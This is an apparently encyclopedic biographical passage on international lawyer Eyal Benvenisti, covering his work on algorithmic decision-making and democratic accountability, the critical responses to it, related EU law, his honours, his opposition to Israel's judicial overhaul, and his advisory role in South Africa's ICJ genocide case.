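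In its farewell to him, the Centre described eight years of growth and "ever-increasing numbers" of visitors. This may overstate the growth, since farewells tend to be generous and the period included the pandemic. The Centre received 45 visitors in 2022–23, his last full academic year as director, and 63 in 2023–24, when he was director for only the first three months.

### From trust to accountability

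In 2018, four years after *The Law of Global Governance*, Benvenisti published *Upholding Democracy amid the Challenges of New Technology*, a 74-page article in the *European Journal of International Law*. In it, he considered whether hearings, reasons and review would still work once software was making the decisions.

He begins with the years after the Second World War, when lawyers had what he calls "irrefutable trust" in international organizations. They assumed that legal discipline and judicial review were unnecessary and would only make these bodies less effective. The law therefore shielded the organizations from scrutiny and gave them no inherent obligations, and to some extent it still does. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, victims sued in New York, but American courts dismissed the case because the UN is immune from suit.

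Mistrust of global bodies entered the legal debate only well after the Cold War ended. From the mid-1990s, scholars looked for ways these bodies could regain trust and borrowed mostly from domestic public law, an approach known as global administrative law. Benvenisti stresses that its tools are forms of communication. Officials learn from the people affected at hearings, and those people learn from the reasons officials give. The decisive issue in Yassin Kadi's case was the lack of any such exchange.

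In algorithmic decision-making, software makes or shapes a decision by sorting people or cases by patterns in data. A programmer supplies records of past cases, and the software finds which features tended to go with which outcomes, then scores a new case by its features. Much of the data comes from people who do not know they are supplying it, and nobody needs to ask the person concerned anything. It is also unclear what reasons an official could give afterwards, beyond saying that people with similar records tended to behave in a certain way. Exchange between the official and the person concerned therefore fails in both directions, so Benvenisti thinks the methods of the previous twenty years are poorly suited to such decisions.

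### Dignity and the open mind

Benvenisti makes two more specific objections to algorithms. Lorna McGregor, a human rights lawyer at the University of Essex, sets them out in *Accountability for Governance Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), her response to the article. The objections are easier to understand through her example of a parole decision, in which an algorithm has given a high risk score to a person convicted of a serious crime.

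The software might compare a man who has served fifteen years for armed robbery with earlier prisoners of similar age, offence and record, and find that six in ten of them committed another crime after release. That figure may be accurate for the group, but it does not show whether this man will commit another crime, or whether any of the features he shares with the group causes crime.

Benvenisti's first objection is that keeping the prisoner in prison on the basis of the software's score violates his dignity. The score sorts him into a group by factors chosen in advance, which Benvenisti calls stereotyping, whereas the law must treat "each individual as being unique". His second objection is that an official with discretion must keep an open mind and be willing to change course after hearing the case, but the software set the score before the hearing. Even if the prisoner has spent the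 past decade training as an electrician and has a job waiting, the score will not change unless the data include such things.

McGregor explains why the usual answer, keeping a human "in the loop", may not be enough. The parole board makes the decision and treats the score as one piece of evidence, so it is free to release the man. But if it does so and he robs someone, its members will have to explain why they ignored a warning, while they are unlikely to be asked why they followed one. The pressure to defer to the score increases with the seriousness of the crime.

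When a human is "on the loop", the algorithm decides and a person reviews the result. A reviewer whose job is only to catch obvious unfairness or discrimination, and who cannot re-examine the facts, will rarely exercise any discretion.

The objection from dignity is the weaker of the two, because people also judge individuals by their group. A board member who has dealt with hundreds of robbers has some expectation of what robbers do, and it may be less accurate than the software's prediction. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that algorithms could correct human biases, as Kikarea and Menashe (2019) note in *The global governance of cyberspace*, the introduction to a journal issue on technology and international law. A decision by a prejudiced official does not obviously respect a person's dignity more than a decision based on a score.

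The point about open minds holds despite this reply. Even a prejudiced official might listen to the electrician, and an appeal body can send the case back if the official plainly did not. But Benvenisti was writing in 2018, mainly about software that scores people. Language models can now read a prisoner's statement and respond to it, so a machine's decision can now include an exchange with the person affected. It is much less clear whether such a system can be open to persuasion in the sense administrative law requires, or how a court would tell.

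### Private information markets and the democratic state

Benvenisti is also concerned about the public. In his account, voters have become "users" who get their information from fragmented, privately owned markets that others manipulate for profit or political advantage. The internet has greatly increased communication, but his account calls into question whether more communication is better, as accountability by communication assumes.

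Kikarea and Menashe explain how this can happen. Nobody can read everything that arrives online, so social media companies select what each person sees, for instance based on that person's earlier preferences. Two neighbours may then follow the same election through quite different facts, and neither can easily find out what the other has seen. This lets the companies, and governments that learn to exploit their systems, influence people in ways that are hard to detect.

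This matters for his earlier work because hearings and published reasons rely on a public that can judge them. A ministry may explain itself fully and still escape criticism if most voters never see the explanation, or see a false version first. Benvenisti concludes that the law of global governance must now protect human dignity and "the very viability of the democratic state", as well as make global bodies accountable.

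A personal feed leaves no common copy for others to check, which is a better reason for new rules than private ownership. Privately owned and partisan media are much older than the internet. Nineteenth-century newspapers had proprietors with political ambitions, and many readers took only the paper they agreed with, but anyone could buy a rival paper and see what its readers were being told.

Benvenisti does not expect companies to fix this themselves, because he thinks the pursuit of profit has slowed their adoption of proper procedures. He also doubts that domestic law is enough, since it varies from country to country and may restrict freedom too much. He holds that public authority can reach cyberspace. Following the Tallinn Manuals, two studies of how international law applies to cyber operations, he points out that cyberspace consists of infrastructure on states' territory, run by people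 under state authority.

His proposal draws on the law of shared rivers, which he had studied since the 1990s. States on a river have duties to one another regardless of who owns the banks. He argues that international law should likewise treat large collections of data, once combined and made anonymous, as a resource that others have a right to access, whoever owns the data. Millions of people in many countries contribute to these collections every day. He links the idea to the "common heritage of mankind", the principle that states apply to the deep seabed. Kikarea and Menashe describe the proposal as giving governments, monitoring agencies and other governance bodies access to the data behind algorithmic decisions, which they need to hold anyone to account.

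Data is easier to share than water, because a regulator can copy a company's records without leaving less for anyone else. But researchers have repeatedly identified individuals in records that were supposed to be anonymous, and some of the governments that would gain access would use it against their own citizens. Limiting access to monitoring bodies would avoid part of that danger, but states would have to agree on which bodies to trust.

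### Two responses and a rejoinder

The European Journal of International Law (2018) published two responses later that year under the heading "Eyal Benvenisti and his Critics". Neither critic rejects his main argument. Lorenzo Casini, an Italian scholar of administrative law, concentrates on false news. In *Googling Democracy* (2018), he calls disinformation probably one of the most harmful threats to democracy at the time.

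His practical remedies include special controls on social media companies that are effectively monopolies, better public education about technology, and neutral bodies or websites that check the news during elections, which several states had already set up. These checkers would help only where people believe they are neutral, and in a badly divided country many will not. Controls on monopolies do not depend on that belief, although a government could abuse them too.

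McGregor argues that most writing on algorithms assumes an organization will use them and looks for ways to make them more transparent. She wants to examine the earlier decision to adopt them. A parole service that abolished its hearings would have to justify this in public, but one that buys software with much the same effect may present it as a technical upgrade.

She gives the example of the UN refugee agency, whose guides from the 1990s allowed computers a limited role in deciding who was a refugee, a process that depended heavily on human judgment. The agency has since moved to registering people by their biometric data, which changes the nature of the process. In policing, officers who follow instructions on a tablet may lose touch with the people on their beat, even if the software is free of bias. An organization with a shrinking budget may also cut other services to pay for its new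 system. McGregor accepts that technology can have the opposite effect, for instance if it takes over a nurse's paperwork and leaves more time for patients.

Her argument partly answers Benvenisti's fear that the old tools of accountability would become redundant. The managers who chose an algorithm can give reasons even if the algorithm cannot, and they can consult the people it will affect before signing the contract. Global administrative law already has methods for that. The approach works best for public bodies, which have mandates and must account for departing from them. It helps less with social media companies, which sort the public's news without having asked the public whether they should.

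Benvenisti replied in *Toward Algorithmic Checks and Balances*, which is about four pages long. He used the phrase again the following March at the Cambridge International Law Journal's *8th Annual Cambridge International Law Conference* (2019), which was about new technologies, democracy and international law. The programme shows that he welcomed the participants on the first day and opened the second with a talk called "'An AI for an AI': Toward Algorithmic Checks and Balances".

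The pun suggests that one algorithm should monitor another, which would fit his argument for access to data. An applicant who is refused a visa cannot see that the agency refuses people from her province twice as often as others with similar records, but a monitoring body with all the files and suitable software could find the pattern quickly. It would still need people to decide whether the difference was justified.

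### Later scholarship and later law

Kikarea and Menashe introduced the journal issue that came out of the conference and used Benvenisti's idea of data as a global commons to connect its articles. One of these, by Petra Molnar, concerns the technologies that governments and international organizations try out on migrants, who often cannot refuse to give their biometric data and may not be able to see it afterwards. Molnar could object to this without the commons theory, but the theory gives migrants a claim to the data as well as a complaint about its collection. Mignot-Mahdavi's review essay *Anti-Solutionism and Anti-Formalism in Global Algorithmic Governance Studies* (2024) cites Benvenisti's article and stresses that digital and older ways of governing exist side by side.

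European law now covers several of the problems he raised. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and seriously affect a person. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily. An organization therefore cannot necessarily avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result. The ruling is close to McGregor's point about the parole board.

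The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further and is taking effect in stages. It forbids systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime from profiling alone, and it classes other tools for estimating the risk of reoffending as high-risk. The people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to overrule them and must be aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. Public bodies must also assess the effect of most such systems on fundamental rights before first using them, which resembles the scrutiny McGregor wanted. Benvenisti's concern about information markets is addressed mainly by another law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they pose to elections and to give approved researchers access to some of their data.

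International organizations remain the main gap. EU law does not bind the UN refugee agency when it scans the irises of people in a camp, and the agency has the same immunity that protected the UN from claims over cholera in Haiti. Kikarea and Menashe thought a comprehensive worldwide treaty on technology was unrealistic and suggested starting with general principles, as governments had done for the ozone layer. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy takes roughly that approach. It opened for signature in 2024 and states outside Europe may join, but its duties fall on states.

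Among the selected publications on Benvenisti's Institut de Droit International profile, the 2018 article is the only one about technology.

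## Honours, editorial posts and public roles

Benvenisti became an associate of the Institut de Droit International in 2011 and a full ("titular") member in 2017. The Institut's members elect new colleagues, usually as associates first. Eleven lawyers founded the Institut in Ghent in 1873, and it received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1904.

Benvenisti's profile at the Institut de Droit International lists four commissions, on UN administration of territory, epidemics, food, and the place of climate obligations in investment law. His treatise on occupation had already covered UN administration, and his article on the WHO had covered epidemics. Much of the Institut's work takes place in commissions, which study a legal question and draft a resolution for the members to debate. The resolutions are not binding, but courts and governments sometimes cite them as evidence of what the law is.

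Since at least 2022, he has also been a member of the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities, which advises the Israeli government on research.

Benvenisti has received the Research Award of Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which honours established scholars from abroad for their work as a whole and invites them to do research with colleagues in Germany. He has also won the Francis Deák Prize, given to a younger author for a single article in the *American Journal of International Law*, and the Landau Prize for science and research, funded by Israel's national lottery. Tel Aviv University also lists the Cheshin Prize, for academic excellence in research, and its own Kadar Prize, for breakthrough work by a senior researcher. Because the Kadar Prize comes from his employer, it is weaker evidence of his standing abroad than election by foreign colleagues.

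### The Hague Academy

The Hague Academy of International Law has offered short courses to students, diplomats and young lawyers since 1923. It teaches at the Peace Palace, where the International Court of Justice also sits. Its scientific board, the Curatorium, invites the lecturers, according to the Peace Palace Library's *Recueil des cours*.

A special course lasts a week and covers one subject, while the General Course runs for the whole session, giving one lecturer time to set out a view of the entire field. The timetable in The Hague Academy of International Law's *2024 Online Summer Courses* has a 50-minute General Course lecture every weekday for three weeks, or twelve and a half hours in total. A special course at the same pace would take a little over four hours.

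Queen Mary University of London's *Professor Fitzmaurice invited to give a General Course at the Hague Academy* describes the invitation as an honour for "the most eminent public international lawyers". The university was praising its own professor, but invitations are scarce. The 2024 summer session on public international law had only one General Course, alongside six special courses.

Benvenisti gave a special course in 2013, which became *The Law of Global Governance*, and another at the Xiamen Academy of International Law in China in 2017. He gave the Hague General Course from 8 to 26 July 2024. The Hague Academy of International Law's *Report 2022, 2023, 2024* lists its title as "States, International Organisations and Courts as Organs of International Law". In law, an organ is a body through which a legal order acts, as a state acts through its ministries, so the title suggests that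 states serve international law as well as make it. The French jurist Georges Scelle held a similar view between the world wars, arguing that national officials act for the international legal order whenever they carry out its rules.

Jan Klabbers, who would soon be named Benvenisti's successor at Cambridge, gave a special course on treaties in the same session. Benvenisti also sat on the four-member jury for the Academy's diploma, which students earn by written and oral examination and which only one candidate received that session. The written paper was about an article by Robert Jennings, an earlier Whewell Professor, on the role of the International Court of Justice.

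In principle, the Academy publishes its courses in a series that now has more than 400 volumes. Benvenisti's 2024 lectures do not seem to be in print yet. General Courses often take several years to appear because lecturers tend to expand them into long books.

### Editorial posts

Benvenisti was a founding co-editor of *Theoretical Inquiries in Law* from 1997 to 2002 and its editor-in-chief from 2003 to 2006. Tel Aviv University's Cegla Center, which he directed for part of that time, publishes the journal. The journal applies philosophy, economics and other disciplines to law. Each issue has a single theme and consists mostly of conference papers, so the editors have to choose subjects and recruit authors as well as judge manuscripts.

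Benvenisti sat on the board of the *American Journal of International Law* from 2009 to 2018, according to Columbia Law School, where he was a visiting professor in 2022. He is now an honorary editor of the journal, which the American Society of International Law has published since 1907. Board members assess submitted articles. The journal published his article *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* while he was on the board. Law journal editors often publish in their own journals, and an online debate gave critics of the article a prompt chance to reply.

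Benvenisti has also co-edited the *British Yearbook of International Law*, an annual dating from 1920. It publishes long articles alongside surveys of British court decisions and government statements on international law. Lawyers use the surveys as evidence of British practice when they argue about customary international law.

### The Forum for Democracy

Israel has a series of Basic Laws rather than a single written constitution, and a simple majority of the Knesset, its parliament, can amend most of them. The Knesset has one chamber, which the governing coalition normally controls, so the Supreme Court is the main check on the government between elections.

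On 4 January 2023, a week after Benjamin Netanyahu formed his sixth government, Justice Minister Yariv Levin presented a plan to weaken judicial checks on the government. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Israel's Renewed Judicial Overhaul* describes the appointment of judges as one of the plan's pillars. A committee of nine chose Israel's judges: two ministers, two Knesset members, three Supreme Court justices and two representatives of the bar. Since 2008, Supreme Court appointments had needed seven votes, so three justices voting together could block a candidate, as could three politicians from the coalition. Levin wanted the coalition to have a majority on the committee. He also wanted to make it harder for the Court to strike down statutes, and to let 61 of the Knesset's 120 members re-enact a statute the Court had struck down, at a time when the coalition held 64 seats.

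Legal academics formed the Israeli Law Professors' Forum for Democracy in response, and Benvenisti is a member. According to the Forum's *Reflection on the Past Months*, more than 150 permanent faculty members, from every law school in the country, took part in its work. The Forum publishes position papers as a group, so his membership does not show that he wrote or approved any particular one.

Two of the papers appeared within three weeks of Levin's announcement. In *The Proper Procedures for the Enactment of Constitutional Reform* (2023), the Forum argued that the changes were too fundamental to count as one more step in the gradual writing of Basic Laws, and that the government was making them without proper procedures. In *Proposed Changes to the Scope of Judicial Review* (2023), it argued that the plan would remove every effective judicial check on the majority's power to legislate.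 The Forum also objected to plans to weaken the attorney general, because ministers could then decide for themselves what the law allowed.

Levin and his allies replied that the Court had taken power nobody had given it. In 1995 it held that it could strike down statutes that conflict with the Basic Laws, although the Knesset had never expressly said so. Fewer than half of the Knesset's members had voted when it passed the two most important of these laws three years earlier. Supporters of the plan also objected that judges could veto their future colleagues, whereas politicians choose the highest judges in the United States and Germany. They complained, too, that the Court could cancel a minister's decision merely because the judges thought it extremely unreasonable.

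The complaint about appointments has some merit, since few democracies give sitting judges so much say over who joins them. But the comparison with other countries leaves out the other limits on their politicians. The United States and Germany have second chambers, strong state governments and constitutions that are hard to amend. The German parliament also elects constitutional judges by a two-thirds majority, which usually requires opposition votes. Levin's plan would have given Israeli politicians similar control over appointments without those other restraints.

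The government passed only parts of the plan. In July 2023 the Knesset barred judges from reviewing whether ministers' decisions were reasonable, but the Supreme Court struck down that amendment by eight votes to seven on 1 January 2024. In March 2025 the Knesset changed the appointments committee, replacing the bar's representatives with lawyers chosen by the coalition and the opposition, starting with the next Knesset. By then the Israeli Law Professors' Forum for Democracy had widened its work. In December 2024 it issued what it calls a "severe warning" about the combined effect of the government's legal measures, and in another paper it defended the courts' protection of asylum seekers.

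### South Africa's genocide case

On 29 December 2023, South Africa sued Israel over the war in Gaza at the International Court of Justice, under the Genocide Convention of 1948. It also asked for provisional measures, which are orders that protect the rights in dispute until the Court gives judgment. The judges ask whether they appear to have jurisdiction, whether the rights claimed are plausible and whether there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. A state does not have to prove genocide to obtain these measures.

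Israel presented its reply on 12 January 2024. The International Court of Justice's *Verbatim Record* (2024) for that day lists Israel's delegation by function. Malcolm Shaw, Christopher Staker, Omri Sender and Galit Raguan appear as "Counsel and Advocates", the lawyers who address the judges. Benvenisti, who did not speak, appears in a separate group, "Counsel", with an official from Israel's National Security Council and another from its foreign ministry. Four days later, Tel Aviv University (2024) described him as a "key contributor" who had been working "behind the scenes", while Raguan and Sender, two of its graduates, spoke in court.

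Benvenisti represented Israel, but only in the formal sense in which the Court's record uses the word for the whole delegation, including assistants and advisers. The record does not connect him with any particular argument.

Several of Benvenisti's colleagues in international law took part in the case. John Dugard and Vaughan Lowe, both members of the Institut de Droit International, appeared for South Africa. Georg Nolte, who had edited *Community Interests Across International Law* with Benvenisti, was one of the judges.

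Israel's advocates argued that South Africa had not shown an intent to destroy the Palestinians of Gaza, and that the fighting should be judged by the laws of war. They also argued that the two governments had no real dispute for the Court to settle, because Israel had offered to discuss South Africa's concerns before the case began. On 26 January the Court ordered Israel to take all measures in its power to prevent acts of genocide, as Nicholson reported in *ICJ Hears Oral Argument from Israel in South Africa v. Israel* (2024). It did not order the halt to military operations that South Africa had requested.

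Benvenisti was not in the delegation when the Court held further hearings in May, but this does not show that he had left the team. Daily Maverick (2024) reported that Gilad Noam, an Israeli deputy attorney general, told the judges that several of Israel's lawyers could not come at such short notice. Only officials appeared. The Court has yet to rule on whether Israel violated the Convention. The Gambia's similar case against Myanmar took seven years to reach judgment, in November 2026, when the judges found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026).

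Benvenisti had publicly disagreed with Israeli governments before, and a lawyer can help a state defend itself without endorsing its policies. In January 2021 he argued on Just Security, an American website on law and national security, that Israel had a legal duty to ensure that Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza were vaccinated against Covid-19. Israel's position was that the Oslo agreements of the 1990s had made the Palestinian Authority responsible for their health. That position is difficult to defend under the Fourth Geneva Convention, which requires an occupant to work with local authorities against contagious disease and does not allow an agreement with those authorities to deprive the inhabitants of its protection.

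### Yale and the Tel Aviv center

Benvenisti returned to Yale Law School in 2025 as the Sidley Austin–Robert D. McLean '70 Visiting Professor of Law, 35 years after completing his doctorate there. After retiring from Cambridge, he became academic director of Tel Aviv University's Center for the Applied Research of Risks to Democracy.

His profile at the center includes several works on democracy he wrote before the 2023 crisis. One, a Hebrew article from 2010, treats judicial review as a way to reduce the gap between what officials and voters know. For example, if a court makes a ministry explain why it approved a power station, residents learn something they can use at the next election, even if the ministry wins the case. This helps answer the charge that judges frustrate democracy, though it supports a power to demand reasons more clearly than a power to strike down statutes.

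In another Hebrew article, Benvenisti argues that, under the principles of human dignity and democracy, the Knesset has no authority to legislate beyond Israel's borders. West Bank Palestinians cannot vote in Knesset elections, yet in 2017 the Knesset passed a law allowing the state to take private Palestinian land on which settlers had built. The Supreme Court struck it down in 2020 because it violated the landowners' rights to property and equality. Benvenisti's objection would apply even to a law that treated the landowners fairly, because they could not vote for the parliament that passed it. His objection is weaker against a law that taxes only settlers, who can vote.
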